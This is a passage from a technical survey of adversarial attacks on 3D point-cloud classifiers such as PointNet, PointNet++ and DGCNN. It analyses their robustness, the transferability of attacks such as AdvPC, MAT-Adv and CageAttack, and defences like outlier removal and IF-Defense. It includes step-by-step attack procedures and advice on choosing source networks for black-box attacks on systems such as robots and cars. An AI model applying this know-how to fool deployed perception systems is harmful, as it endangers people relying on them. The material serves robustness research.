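PointNet++ resists JSMA, which moves up to ten points a long way, but is weaker than PointNet against most attacks that repeatedly adjust the whole cloud. The clearest case is the attack in the fifth row, which creates no large outliers yet fools PointNet++ far more often than PointNet.

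Some of the difference follows from how many points a network relies on. Suppose the margin depends equally on n points, and that moving each of them by 1 in its worst direction lowers the margin by 1 in total.

- Moving one point by a distance d lowers the margin by d/n.
- Spending an L2 budget of B evenly over the n points lowers it by B/√n.
- Moving every point by up to ε lowers it by ε, whatever n is.

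Spreading a network's reliance from one point to 100 makes the one-point attack 100 times weaker and the L2 attack ten times weaker, but does not weaken an attack that can move every point. A network that relies on many points should therefore do better against dropping and JSMA, but no better against PGD with an L∞ budget. The tests of PointNet++ and DGCNN roughly match this prediction.

The calculation does not explain why either network would do worse than PointNet. With the L2 budget, where spreading should help, PGD left DGCNN with 55.3% accuracy and PointNet with 80.0%. The gap was similar on real scans, with accuracies of 22.8% and 40.2%. DGCNN must therefore be more sensitive to small movements overall and also rely on more points.

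### What one moved point changes in each network

Tracing one point through each network suggests where that sensitivity comes from. The estimates below assume 1,024 points spread over a sphere of radius 1, where neighbours are about 0.055 apart.

In PointNet without alignment networks, moving a point changes only that point's 1,024 features. The output changes only if the point has the largest value in the cloud for at least one feature before or after the move, and the design does not limit how large that value can become.

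In PointNet++, each first-round group covers a radius of 0.2 and contains about ten points, and each point belongs to about five groups. Moving a point changes its position relative to the centres of those groups. Half of the points are centres, and moving one of these changes the relative position of every other point in its group and can change which points the farthest-point sampling picks next.

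A point that moves far enough leaves its groups. For example, a one-dimensional group might have its centre at 0, a radius of 0.2 and two other points at 0.05 and 0.15. Its feature is the largest offset from the centre.

| Position of the outer point | Points in the group | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Both | 0.15 |
| 0.19 | Both | 0.19 |
| 0.21 | Inner point only | 0.05 |
| 5 | Inner point only | 0.05 |

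The feature rises with the movement until the point crosses the boundary, then drops suddenly and stays there. The group ignores the stray point completely. (Explanations of PointNet++ sometimes describe this as averaging the stray point out, but the network takes a maximum over each group, not an average.)

JSMA moves each point it picks by 0.87, more than four times the radius of a PointNet++ group, so on that network the attack works much like deleting ten points and adding ten isolated ones elsewhere. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' explanation that grouping nearby features lets PointNet++ ignore large movements.

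DGCNN's first layer has 20,480 edges, 20 for each point. Moving one point changes its own 20 edges and, on average, another 20 from points that list it as a neighbour, so the features of about 21 points can change. In the second layer, the change can spread to every point that has one of those 21 as a neighbour, which could be several hundred points, and by the fourth layer it can reach the whole cloud. These are upper limits, because neighbourhoods overlap and taking the maximum over 20 neighbours removes many small changes.

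A stray point affects DGCNN differently from PointNet++ because DGCNN has no cut-off distance. Each point always has 20 neighbours, however far away they are. The stray point is no longer among other points' neighbours, but its own 20 edges now have very large offsets, which can produce extreme features that reach the final pooling layer.

### How far the single point has to go

The one-point attack fits this account once the distances are included.

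| Network | One-point success | Average Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.86 |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 |

The attack succeeds most often against PointNet++, but it has to move the point about 16 times the cloud's radius away from the object, which any of the usual perturbation budgets would rule out. If software rescaled the attacked cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1, as researchers do before training, the object would shrink to about a sixteenth of its size.

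The attack can still succeed against PointNet++ at that distance. Farthest-point sampling almost certainly picks the stray point as a centre, since it is farther away than any other point. The point is alone in its group in both rounds, so its relative position is zero and does not encode the distance. In the standard code, however, the final small PointNet also receives the coordinates of the 128 remaining centres. The stray point probably influences the result through its coordinates at this stage, which would explain why they have to be so extreme.

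The critical traversal attack, which adds points until it succeeds, shows the same order. It needed average Hausdorff distances of 0.82 on PointNet, 1.48 on DGCNN and 8.90 on PointNet++.

Tan and Kotthaus attribute the differences to how widely each network spreads a point's contribution. PointNet uses only the point itself, DGCNN adds its neighbours, and PointNet++ combines groups of several sizes, so they expected PointNet++ to be the most stable. The distances support that order. The exact distances are less reliable because Tan and Kotthaus tuned the step size on PointNet, and a finer search might find shorter movements on the other two networks.

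### Why small shifts can hurt the newer networks more

The design that protects PointNet++ from stray points may also make it sensitive to small shifts. Zhang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that clean objects produce groups of points with a regular structure, while an attacked cloud produces differently structured groups whose features the network has not learned to handle.

A rough calculation shows that the groups change. If every point moves 0.03 along the surface in a random direction, about one of the ten points in each group is replaced, even without counting the centre's movement. Moving every point by 0.03 gives a total L2 distance of about 1, the same as the budget in Liu and colleagues' tests.

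The magnitude of the input values may matter more than which points are grouped together. PointNet's first layer receives coordinates that range from −1 to 1, so a shift of 0.03 is small. PointNet++ receives offsets of at most 0.2 in its first round, and DGCNN receives offsets to the nearest 20 points, the closest of which are about 0.055 away. If two such close neighbours each move 0.03 in opposite directions, the offset between them can more than double. To recognise an edge or a curve from such small differences, a network has to amplify them, which also amplifies the attacker's changes.

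If this explanation is right, the newer networks should do better when neighbouring points move together, because the offsets between them stay the same. The results for HiT-ADV, which spreads its movements smoothly over whole regions, match this. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the attack left PointNet with 41.9% accuracy and DGCNN with 70.1%, although DGCNN did worse than PointNet against every other point-shifting attack they ran. In Jung and colleagues' version, accuracy was 0.9% for PointNet, 19.7% for DGCNN and 65.3% for PointNet++.

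MAT-Adv, which alters the spheres inside an object, also produces smooth results but doesn't follow this pattern. On ShapeNet Part, with a budget of 0.18, it fooled PointNet 81.0% of the time, PointNet++ 98.9% and DGCNN 99.3%. Tang and colleagues rebuild the cloud by sampling new points from the altered spheres, which changes the small offsets between neighbouring points even where the surface stays smooth. That may be why the newer networks lose their advantage.

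### Is DGCNN's robustness to gradient attacks real?

Zhang and colleagues also attributed DGCNN's good results in their test to "shattered gradients", which they wrote arise because its dynamic graph disturbs the gradient on its way back to the input. The term comes from research on image classifiers and describes gradients that are missing or wrong, so that following them does little to raise the loss. A network with such gradients seems robust because the attack misses small changes that would fool it. If this were true of DGCNN, a better attack would remove its advantage.

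A plausible mechanism is that backpropagation treats the list of neighbours as fixed, so the gradient is correct only until a movement changes the list. The features can then jump, as in the one-dimensional example above, and the gradient doesn't predict the jump. But PointNet++ chooses its centres and groups in the same non-differentiable way, and Zhang and colleagues found it less robust than PointNet, so this mechanism alone can't explain why DGCNN was the most robust. The main difference between DGCNN and PointNet++ is that DGCNN rebuilds its lists at every layer, from features that the attack has already changed.

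Stronger attacks show fairly clearly how robust the architectures themselves are. Alonso and colleagues' 2026 tests on ModelNet40 include one single-step attack and three iterative ones.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | DGCNN's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 62.8% | 73.5% | 80.9% | First |
| BIM, L∞ | 14.4% | 18.2% | 23.2% | First |
| PGD, 20 steps, L∞ | 11.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | Last |
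| PGD, 20 steps, L2 | 80.0% | 84.4% | 55.3% | Last |

DGCNN is the most robust of the three networks under the one-step attack but the least robust under both versions of PGD. BIM and PGD with an L∞ budget are almost the same computation, so they probably rank the networks differently because of settings such as the step size. The more damaging attack is the better measure of DGCNN's robustness, because a weak attack can only make a network look more robust than it is.

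The 2026 L2 result comes closest to directly contradicting Zhang and colleagues. Both attacks followed the gradient of the whole cloud, but DGCNN came first in the earlier test and last in the 2026 one, by almost 25 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests used different distance measures, numbers of points and trained networks, but it shows that DGCNN's earlier lead isn't a stable property of the design.

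Results from other papers support this. Huang and colleagues' 100-step gradient attack, which limited movement to 0.5, reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 0.0% on both ModelNet40 and ShapeNet, and PointNet's to 1.6% and 0.3%, respectively. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the C&W shifting attack fooled DGCNN on 100% of clouds from ShapeNet Part and ModelNet10 with an L∞ budget of 0.18. These results suggest that DGCNN kept 30.6% accuracy under Jung and colleagues' PGD attack because that attack was weaker.

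So the robustness was mostly illusory. DGCNN's gradient seems to be correct at the starting position but to go out of date quickly as the points move. One large step then overshoots, while an attack that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient succeeds. "Shattered" is probably too strong a word for this, because with truly useless gradients, 20 steps would hardly do better than one, and gradient attacks would not reach 100% success. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that PointNet++ has the same problem, since it did better than PointNet against a single step on the 40 classes but worse against ten steps.

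This evidence is indirect. A direct test would attack the same DGCNN once with gradients and once without them, for instance by nudging each coordinate and measuring the change in the loss. If the attack without gradients did more damage within the same budget, the gradients would be misleading. Another test would compare the loss predicted from the gradient with the actual loss, once with the graph frozen and once with it rebuilt. If neighbour changes play no part, the two results should be similar.

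The same doubt applies to the dropping results, because the saliency score depends on the gradient. If the gradient goes out of date quickly, it could rank DGCNN's points badly and make DGCNN look more robust to dropping than it is. Ranking the points by deleting each one in turn and measuring the loss would avoid this problem, but it would take about 1,000 runs of the network per round.

### Are PointNet++'s high scores in 2026 real?

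In Jung and colleagues' tests, PointNet++ is the network with suspiciously good results, under gradient attacks as well as C&W shifting. Its accuracy was 48.2% under PGD and 51.1% under the iterative gradient attack, while PointNet's fell to about 12%. On ScanObjectNN, its accuracy under the same two attacks was 28.4% and 31.8%, compared with about 10% for PointNet.

Other researchers have fooled undefended PointNet++ networks with the same kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues used ten gradient steps to fool their network on 96.4% of the clouds it had classified correctly. Alonso and colleagues reduced their network's accuracy to 11.6% on ModelNet40 and 0.0% on ScanObjectNN. Tang and colleagues' C&W shifting attack, with an L∞ budget of 0.18, succeeded on every cloud from ShapeNet Part and ModelNet10.

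As with C&W, the most likely cause is the attacks' settings. In the same test, SI-Adv left PointNet++ with only 1.8% accuracy, even though an attack that moves points only along the surface should be harder than one that can move them anywhere.

Some implementations choose the first centre at random, which could also play a part because each gradient is then correct only for the groups of a single run. An attacker can deal with this by averaging the gradient over several runs. If Jung and colleagues' PointNet++ chose its first centre at random and the attacks didn't average, part of its robustness would be illusory, for a reason similar to the one Zhang and colleagues suggested for DGCNN.

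### Replacing the maximum in PointNet

Comparing the three networks can't isolate one cause, because they differ in many ways at once. Tan and Kotthaus ran a more controlled experiment, replacing only the max pooling in PointNet's last layer with an average, a sum or a median. They trained each version and repeated the one-point attack.

The toy network's third feature records height, with values of 0 for A and B, 3 for C and 0.5 for D. Suppose the attacker lifts C from 3 to 11.

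| Pooling | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 11 |
| Average | 0.875 | 2.875 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The maximum changes by as much as C moves. The average changes by a quarter of that, or by 1/1,024 of it in a full-sized cloud. The median doesn't change, and it could never change by more than 0.25 wherever C moved. A sum changes by as much as the maximum, but in a full-sized cloud it adds up 1,024 values, so one point matters much less in proportion.

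The results on ModelNet40 follow this order only in part.

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | One-point success | Average Hausdorff distance | Points that support the answer | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% | 0.86 | 397 | 0.91 |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% | 2.96 | 719 | 0.53 |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% | 2.53 | 868 | 0.49 |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% | 0.10 | 548 | 0.57 |

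The last two columns come from integrated gradients. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all points contribute equally and close to 1 when a few contribute almost everything. PointNet with max pooling scores 0.91, which is good evidence that it relies on a small number of points. With average pooling, the contributions are much more even, the attack succeeds less than half as often, and the point has to move more than three times as far.

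Tan and Kotthaus suggest that spreading the contributions over more points makes a network more robust, but they acknowledge that the median is an exception. Its Gini coefficient is slightly higher than the average's, meaning its contributions are spread less evenly, yet the attack almost never works on it because it is insensitive to extreme values. How evenly a network relies on its points is therefore separate from how far a single point can push a feature, which the median strictly limits.

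The gap between average and sum is harder to explain. For clouds of 1,024 points, the sum is 1,024 times the average, so the two networks can compute the same functions if the next layer uses smaller weights. The differences in accuracy and attack success must come from training, or from how the attack's settings suited each network. The 44.8% and 16.7% figures are therefore unreliable measures of the pooling operations themselves.

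Each replacement also lowers accuracy on clean clouds, by 3.3 percentage points for the average, 10.4 for the sum and 12.6 for the median. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of failed attacks gives a rough estimate of accuracy under the one-point attack: about 1% with the maximum, 46% with the average, 64% with the sum and 74% with the median. By this estimate, the median is the best choice if one-point attacks are common, although it has the lowest accuracy when there are no attacks.

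The experiment covers only one-point attacks, to which max pooling is most vulnerable. Max pooling also protects non-critical points from gradient attacks by giving them no gradient, and average pooling removes that protection because it gives every point one. An average-pooling PointNet could therefore resist a single stray point and still be easy to fool by moving every point slightly, as PointNet++ was in Liu and colleagues' tests.

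## Does an attack built on one network fool another?

An attack built on one network usually doesn't fool another unless the attacker designs it to. The attacks described so far mostly assume that the attacker has the victim's weights, but the maker of a robot or a car has no reason to publish them. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute, called the source network, build the attack on it, and submit the altered cloud to the victim, called the receiving network. If the cloud fools both, the attack has transferred. The attacker never has to query the victim while building the attack, so there is no suspicious burst of traffic.

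### How papers count success

If an attack on 100 clouds fools the source network on 40 of them, and 12 of those also fool the receiving network, the transfer rate is 30% of the clouds that fooled the source, or 12% of all the clouds. Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues calculated the rate the first way.

The receiving network's ordinary errors also count toward an attack's success rate unless researchers exclude the clouds that network already misclassifies. If the network is 90% accurate on clean clouds, an attack that changed nothing would score 10%. Tang and colleagues excluded the misclassified clouds, while Zhang and colleagues kept them but reported accuracy before and after the attack, so readers can correct for them.

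### Early attacks rarely transferred

Xiang and colleagues tested the adversarial clouds they had built against PointNet on four other networks. They had designed each cloud to make PointNet predict a chosen class, but in this test they counted any wrong answer as a success.

| Attack on PointNet | Fools PointNet++ | Fools DGCNN | Fools a PointNet trained with augmented data | Fools a PointNet with different starting weights |
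|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Added points (Hausdorff) | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Added points (Chamfer) | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Three small airplanes | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

In the last column, the receiving network has the same design as the source and differs only in its initial random weights, yet shifted points fooled it just 5.5% of the time. Differences between architectures therefore can't be the main reason for the poor transfer. Clusters transferred much better between PointNets, probably because the attack places them where objects of the target class have their critical points, and two PointNets trained on the same objects are likely to rely on similar places.

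Xiang and colleagues suggested that special properties of 3D networks might explain the low transfer rates. A simpler explanation is that they searched for the smallest change that succeeded. A second toy network has the same three features as the first, but halves the second and third maxima and subtracts 3 instead of 5. Its margin on the toy cloud is 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 3 = 1, the same as the first network's.

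| Movement of A, B and C | Margin on the source | Margin on the receiving network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 each | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 each | −0.5 | 0 |

An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary of the network it was built on fails to fool a second network. Moving each point 50% farther would have fooled both.

Liu and colleagues didn't search for the smallest change, and they got higher transfer rates between PointNet and PointNet++ on their 16 distinctive classes. The last column of the table below is the product of the two before it.

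| Attack | Fools the source | Share of those that also fool the other network | Fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet to PointNet++, one step | 39.8% | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| PointNet to PointNet++, ten steps | 74.2% | 14.7% | 10.9% |
| PointNet++ to PointNet, one step | 36.1% | 29.3% | 10.6% |
| PointNet++ to PointNet, ten steps | 92.2% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Liu and colleagues took the gap between 30.6% and 14.7% as a sign of overfitting, as in earlier work on images. In this explanation, an attack with more steps exploits quirks of the source that other networks don't share. That may be right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Each attack fooled both networks on about the same share of clouds. The ten-step attack also fooled the source on many harder clouds, which lowered its transfer rate, and it moved the points less than the single-step attack did.

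### Momentum, and a result that doesn't fit

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Zhang and colleagues added it to their pointwise gradient attack:

g_new = μ · g_old + (current gradient) / (its L2 length)

x_new = x_old − α · g_new

Here α sets the step size and μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. If the gradient keeps pointing left while flipping between up and down, the vertical parts largely cancel and the leftward part builds up. This should help the attack transfer if the steady directions reflect the object and the flipping ones reflect peculiarities of the source network.

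The table gives the receiving network's accuracy before and after the attack, counting only clouds that fooled the source network. Both attacks had a Chamfer budget of 0.03.

| Source and receiving network | Plain attack | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet to PointNet++ | 94.6% → 94.2% | 80.3% → 5.5% |
| PointNet to DGCNN | 88.6% → 87.0% | 90.1% → 4.8% |
| PointNet++ to PointNet | 89.8% → 83.0% | 91.4% → 2.3% |
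| PointNet++ to DGCNN | 84.4% → 81.6% | 93.7% → 2.8% |
| DGCNN to PointNet | 92.6% → 87.5% | 80.8% → 9.1% |
| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 95.9% → 94.6% | 71.2% → 19.7% |

The two columns cover different clouds, since PointNet++ starts at 94.6% in one and 80.3% in the other, but this explains little of the difference. An attack that almost never transferred did so almost always once momentum was added. None of the later attacks designed for transfer transfers as well between these three networks.

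The budget doesn't look large enough to explain this. Spread evenly over the points, it comes to an L2 distance of about 1, the same as in Liu and colleagues' single-step attack, which transferred 30.6% of the time.

Longer steps are a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues typically set μ to 1, so earlier gradients keep their full weight. If the gradient keeps the same direction, the steps have lengths α, 2α, 3α and so on, and ten of them cover 55α instead of 10α. One-sided Chamfer distance also ignores movement along the surface, so it would stay close to zero even if every point of a chair slid onto one leg. Momentum may therefore have moved points much farther than the plain attack did.

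Ordinary attacks transfer when they move points far enough. In baseline tests from *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, three gradient attacks built on PointNet, with a per-coordinate limit of 0.32, fooled PointNet++ 68% to 78% of the time. Their squared Chamfer distances correspond to typical displacements of roughly 0.15 to 0.31. Zhang and colleagues' transfer tables don't list L2 distances or step counts, so readers can't check whether their momentum attack moved points that far. Their result remains unexplained, and it would be unwise to expect 95% transfer from momentum alone.

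### Making the attack survive a reconstruction

Most later methods require the altered cloud to fool the source network even after it is changed further. An attack that works only on the source's exact decision boundary is then less likely to pass.

Hamdi and colleagues used an autoencoder in their attack, AdvPC. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes a cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the cloud from it. Trained on ordinary objects, it tends to rebuild ordinary objects and lose odd details. The attack works as follows:

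1. Train the autoencoder on the same data as the classifier, then freeze it.
2. Run the altered cloud through the source classifier and compute the C&W loss f.
3. Run the altered cloud through the autoencoder, classify the rebuilt version and compute f again.
4. Add the two losses with weights 1 − γ and γ, and follow the gradient of the total back to the points.
5. Cut any coordinate change that exceeds the L∞ budget, and repeat.

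When γ is zero, AdvPC is an ordinary PGD attack. Hamdi and colleagues reported that AdvPC raised transfer success by up to 40% compared with earlier attacks.

The AOF attack, from *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency* (2022), replaces the autoencoder with a filter that extracts the cloud's low-frequency part, which holds the broad shape without the fine detail. The attack combines the loss on this part with the loss on the whole cloud. PF-Attack (2023) splits the change made to the cloud into a main part and sub-parts and optimises them together.

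Tang and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, MAT-Adv, which attacks the spheres inside an object. MAT-Adv uses an autoencoder, which gives each sphere learned features as well as a centre and a radius. The table shows transfer rates on ShapeNet Part with an L∞ budget of 0.45.

| Source and receiving network | C&W shifting | AdvPC | AOF | PF-Attack | MAT-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
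| PointNet to PointNet++ | 1.2% | 18.7% | 33.1% | 31.5% | 54.1% |
| PointNet to DGCNN | 1.6% | 14.1% | 24.0% | 23.2% | 48.0% |
| PointNet++ to PointNet | 2.3% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 33.9% | 55.4% |
| PointNet++ to DGCNN | 1.6% | 23.9% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 61.2% |
| DGCNN to PointNet | 2.6% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 39.1% | 44.2% |
| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 0.5% | 37.5% | 31.7% | 40.2% | 54.6% |

The C&W column closely matches what Xiang and colleagues found in 2018. The C&W rates were also about the same with a budget of 0.18, as expected of an attack that searches for the smallest change and so doesn't need a larger budget. MAT-Adv depends heavily on the budget. At 0.18 its rates were between 20% and 30%, and AdvPC did better than MAT-Adv when transferring from DGCNN to PointNet++, with 27.4% against 25.8%.

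MAT-Adv transferred better when it left out the changes to a random half of the spheres at each step. When it kept all the changes, the transfer rate from PointNet to PointNet++ fell from 54.1% to 44.4%. Tang and colleagues credit the attack's success to the spheres, which describe the object's basic geometry. But geometry is at most part of the explanation, because transfer in their tests was high only when the attack also altered the learned features, which have no such plain geometric meaning.

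### Training a transformation to resist the attack

Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, made the change to the cloud as harmful to the attack as possible. Their attack moves each point along its surface normal by at most 0.02, about a third of the typical gap between points. A small transformation network then tries to undo the damage:

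1. Alter the cloud for 500 steps so that it fools the source both directly and after passing through the transformation.
2. Train the transformation for 50 steps to make the source classify the altered cloud correctly again, while keeping clean clouds correct and the distortion small.
3. Repeat both steps ten times.
4. Freeze the transformation and build the final attack through it.

The transformation ended up combining shifts, rotations and shears of the cloud. Liu and Hu also tried random versions of these changes, applied point by point.

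| Source and receiving network | No transformation | Random changes | Trained transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet to PointNet++ | 14.6% | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| PointNet to DGCNN | 4.4% | 26.8% | 42.2% |
| PointNet++ to PointNet | 11.7% | 28.8% | 42.4% |
| PointNet++ to DGCNN | 23.2% | 44.1% | 62.4% |
| DGCNN to PointNet | 18.7% | 42.6% | 67.1% |
| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 29.9% | 51.9% | 76.7% |

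Most of the gain comes from the transformation, since it also raised the transfer success rate of a plain gradient attack between PointNet and PointNet++ from 4.0% to 38.3%. Random changes need no training and produce more than half of the improvement in most rows.

These rates are surprisingly high for such small movements. MAT-Adv reached at most 30% with a nominal limit nine times as large. The datasets differ, though, and Liu and Hu used only 250 clouds, all of which the networks had classified correctly before the attack. The two 2025 comparisons for MAT-Adv and CageAttack leave out Liu and Hu's attack, so they don't test its lead over newer methods.

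### Bending the object

CageAttack, which bends the whole object, transfers well without a loss term designed for transfer. In *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, adversarial clouds built on PointNet fooled PointNet++ 66.0% of the time and DGCNN 68.6% of the time on ModelNet40. Those built on DGCNN fooled PointNet 78.0% of the time and PointNet++ 84.5% of the time. The rates were lower on ShapeNet Part, from 24.1% to 58.6%.

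A change to the shape affects every network, whichever points it relies on. But smooth bending isn't enough, because HiT-ADV also bends regions smoothly and its clouds transferred only 8.7% to 11.8% of the time between the same networks. The size of the change probably matters more. The paper tuned each attack for its highest success on the source instead of giving them all the same budget. Under those settings, C&W shifting transferred from PointNet to DGCNN 16.9% of the time, about nine times Xiang and colleagues' figure. The rates therefore show what each attack can do, but not which is best for a given amount of change.

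### Newer networks

An attacker may have access only to an old network. The table shows how well attacks built on DGCNN transfer to newer networks, including Mamba3D (2024), which is based on a state-space model, and two transformers, PCT and Point Transformer.

| Receiving network | MAT-Adv, ShapeNet Part, budget 0.45 | CageAttack, ModelNet40 | Liu and Hu, ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CurveNet | 24.7% | – | – |
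| PCT | 29.5% | 47.9% | – |
| Point Transformer | 23.6% | – | 73.5% |
| PointMLP | – | 21.3% | 62.1% |
| Mamba3D | 72.9% | 53.1% | – |

Mamba3D is the newest network here and the easiest to fool in both tests that include it. Tang and colleagues cite this as evidence that MAT-Adv works on very different designs. However, AdvPC also fooled Mamba3D 52.2% of the time at a budget of 0.18, compared with 12.7% for CurveNet, so the network may simply be fragile. Adding random noise of the same size would show whether it also fails without an adversarial attack.

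### Attacking without a source network

The 2025 diffusion attack doesn't need gradients from a classifier. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into objects by removing a little noise at a time. The attacker gives the model a compressed description of an object from a different class, then uses 100 of the model's steps to push the clean cloud toward that object. A density-aware version of Chamfer distance keeps each step's result close to the previous one, and a squared-distance penalty pulls in stray points.

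The paper reports success rates of 86% on PointNet++, 87% on CurveNet and 86% on PointConv, a network that applies convolutions to points. These figures are hard to compare with the others for two reasons. The success formula counts every wrong answer, including those the network would have given without the attack. It is also unclear how much feedback the attacker needs, because the paper presents the attack as independent of the victim but describes a step that uses queries to make it more effective.

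Another problem with the attack is how far it moves the points. Its squared Chamfer distance of 0.017 corresponds to a typical displacement of about 0.13. Moving a table's points that far towards a chair's shape could make the table look somewhat like a chair, and classifying it as a chair would then be less of a mistake.

### Between point clouds and images

Attacks on point-cloud networks also transfer, to a degree, to image networks. Zhang and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into point clouds, using each pixel's brightness as its height, and attacked a PointNet trained on them. Converted back into images, the altered clouds reduced an image network's accuracy from 99.1% to 60.8%, though they no longer looked like natural digits. In the other direction, PointNet kept 98.9% accuracy on images that fooled the image network every time.

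Xiang and colleagues found similar protection, but their conversion to point clouds first made every pixel black or white. At one attack strength, the image network scored 18.7% on the attacked digits and PointNet scored 96.8%. The image network scored 86.2% when its input was also made black and white, so this step had removed most of the attack before the digits reached PointNet.

### Do dropped clouds transfer?

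None of the transfer tests above covers dropping points. The diffusion paper includes an attack that drops 400 points, but only as a white-box baseline. The best evidence is indirect: Naderi and colleagues' ranking of points, which uses only the cloud's geometry, worked on four networks, so dropping should transfer fairly well. The size of the effect is unknown and probably depends on how many points the attack drops.

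### Which source network works best?

A fair comparison of source networks requires keeping the receiving network the same. Each cell below shows the better of the two possible sources and the results for both.

| Test | Receiving PointNet | Receiving PointNet++ | Receiving DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, accuracy left (Zhang and colleagues) | PointNet++ (2.3% v. 9.1%) | PointNet (5.5% v. 19.7%) | PointNet++ (2.8% v. 4.8%) |
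| Trained transformation, success (Liu and Hu) | DGCNN (67.1% v. 42.4%) | DGCNN (76.7% v. 54.6%) | PointNet++ (62.4% v. 42.2%) |
| MAT-Adv on ShapeNet Part, success | PointNet++ (55.4% v. 44.2%) | DGCNN (54.6% v. 54.1%) | PointNet++ (61.2% v. 48.0%) |
| MAT-Adv on ModelNet10, success | DGCNN (75.2% v. 47.6%) | DGCNN (83.6% v. 47.5%) | PointNet++ (61.1% v. 49.6%) |

In every row, attacks built on PointNet++ work better against DGCNN than attacks built on PointNet. Attacks built on DGCNN also work better against PointNet++ than those built on PointNet in three of the four rows, and CageAttack's results agree. PointNet++ and DGCNN both compare neighbouring points, so an attack on one probably disturbs features that the other also uses. The tests are split on whether attacks built on PointNet++ or DGCNN work better against PointNet.

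One exception is the momentum test, whose DGCNN percentages are consistent with a sample of only 198 clouds. The other is the diffusion paper's baselines, where all three gradient attacks fooled PointNet++ more often when built on PointNet than on DGCNN. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design would do best to build the attack on PointNet++ or DGCNN, or on both together.

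## Do defences stop these attacks?

Defences stop many attacks, but far fewer when the attacker accounts for the defence. A defender can delete suspicious points, rebuild the object's shape, train the network on attacked clouds, or reject clouds whose classification is unstable. Each method works better against some edits than others, since deleting stray points, for example, doesn't replace missing ones.

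A defence-aware attack, which many papers call "adaptive", is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Whether a defence has been tested against one matters more than its accuracy in an ordinary test.

### Outlier removal and random sampling

Outlier removal deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. For each point xᵢ, the defender computes dᵢ, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

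dᵢ > μ + α · σ

Here μ is the mean of all the dᵢ in the cloud, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets how strict the rule is. Liu and colleagues used k = 10 and α = 1. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used k = 2 and α = 1.1.

Liu and colleagues compared three defences on their 16 distinctive classes: outlier removal, deleting the 100 points with the largest gradients, and adversarial training. The table gives PointNet's error rate on clouds that it originally classified correctly.

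| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Deleting 100 high-gradient points | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| One step, whole cloud | 39.8% | 4.6% | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Ten steps, whole cloud | 74.2% | 16.2% | 19.9% | 37.1% |
| Ten steps, per point | 64.5% | 19.7% | 32.2% | 59.1% |
| JSMA | 40.9% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 9.0% |

Outlier removal did best against all four attacks. This is easy to explain for JSMA, which moves a few points a long way. But outlier removal also cut the error rate from 45.2% to 10.9% when the attack limited each movement to the typical gap between points, which should leave few outliers.

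Part of the benefit probably comes from any disturbance to the cloud, since small changes can undo attacks that stop near the decision boundary. Results from random sampling support this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues deleted 500 of 1,024 points at random, PointNet's accuracy under C&W shifting rose from 0.7% to 64.7%. Outlier removal raised it to 81.4%.

Random sampling works better against added clusters and small objects, whose points have close neighbours and so don't look like outliers. Against three added objects, it gave 92.4% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for a defence based on outlier removal. (PointNet's accuracy on the full set of clean clouds was only 88.3%, so this test probably used easier objects.)

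Outlier removal can also delete points that belong to the object. In the toy cloud, with k = 1 and α = 1.1, the threshold is 2.28 and C's nearest neighbour is 2.55 away, so the rule deletes C from the clean cloud and the margin falls from 1 to −1.5. Real clouds are much denser, so outlier removal usually lowers accuracy by only a few percentage points. The more serious weakness is that attacks such as SI-Adv slide points along the surface, which creates few outliers to remove.

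### Restoring the shape

DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses an upsampling network, PU-Net, to turn the remaining points into a denser, more even cloud of 2,048. Zhou and colleagues hoped this would bring the cloud back to the object's natural surface. Against C&W shifting, most of the gain came from outlier removal, which gave 81.4% accuracy on its own. Upsampling alone gave 23.9%, and the two together gave 84.5%.

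The extra points that DUP-Net adds make DGCNN less accurate. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that DUP-Net lowered DGCNN's accuracy on clean clouds from 91.5% to 53.5%. The 20 neighbours DGCNN uses for each point cover a smaller area in the denser cloud than they did in training.

Wu and colleagues' own defence, IF-Defense, uses a network that has learned the shapes of clean objects:

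1. Remove outliers.
2. Feed the remaining points to the shape network, which predicts how likely any position in space is to lie inside the object. The predicted surface is where this probability equals a set value.
3. Move the points for 200 steps to bring them onto that surface and push close neighbours apart.
4. Classify the restored cloud.

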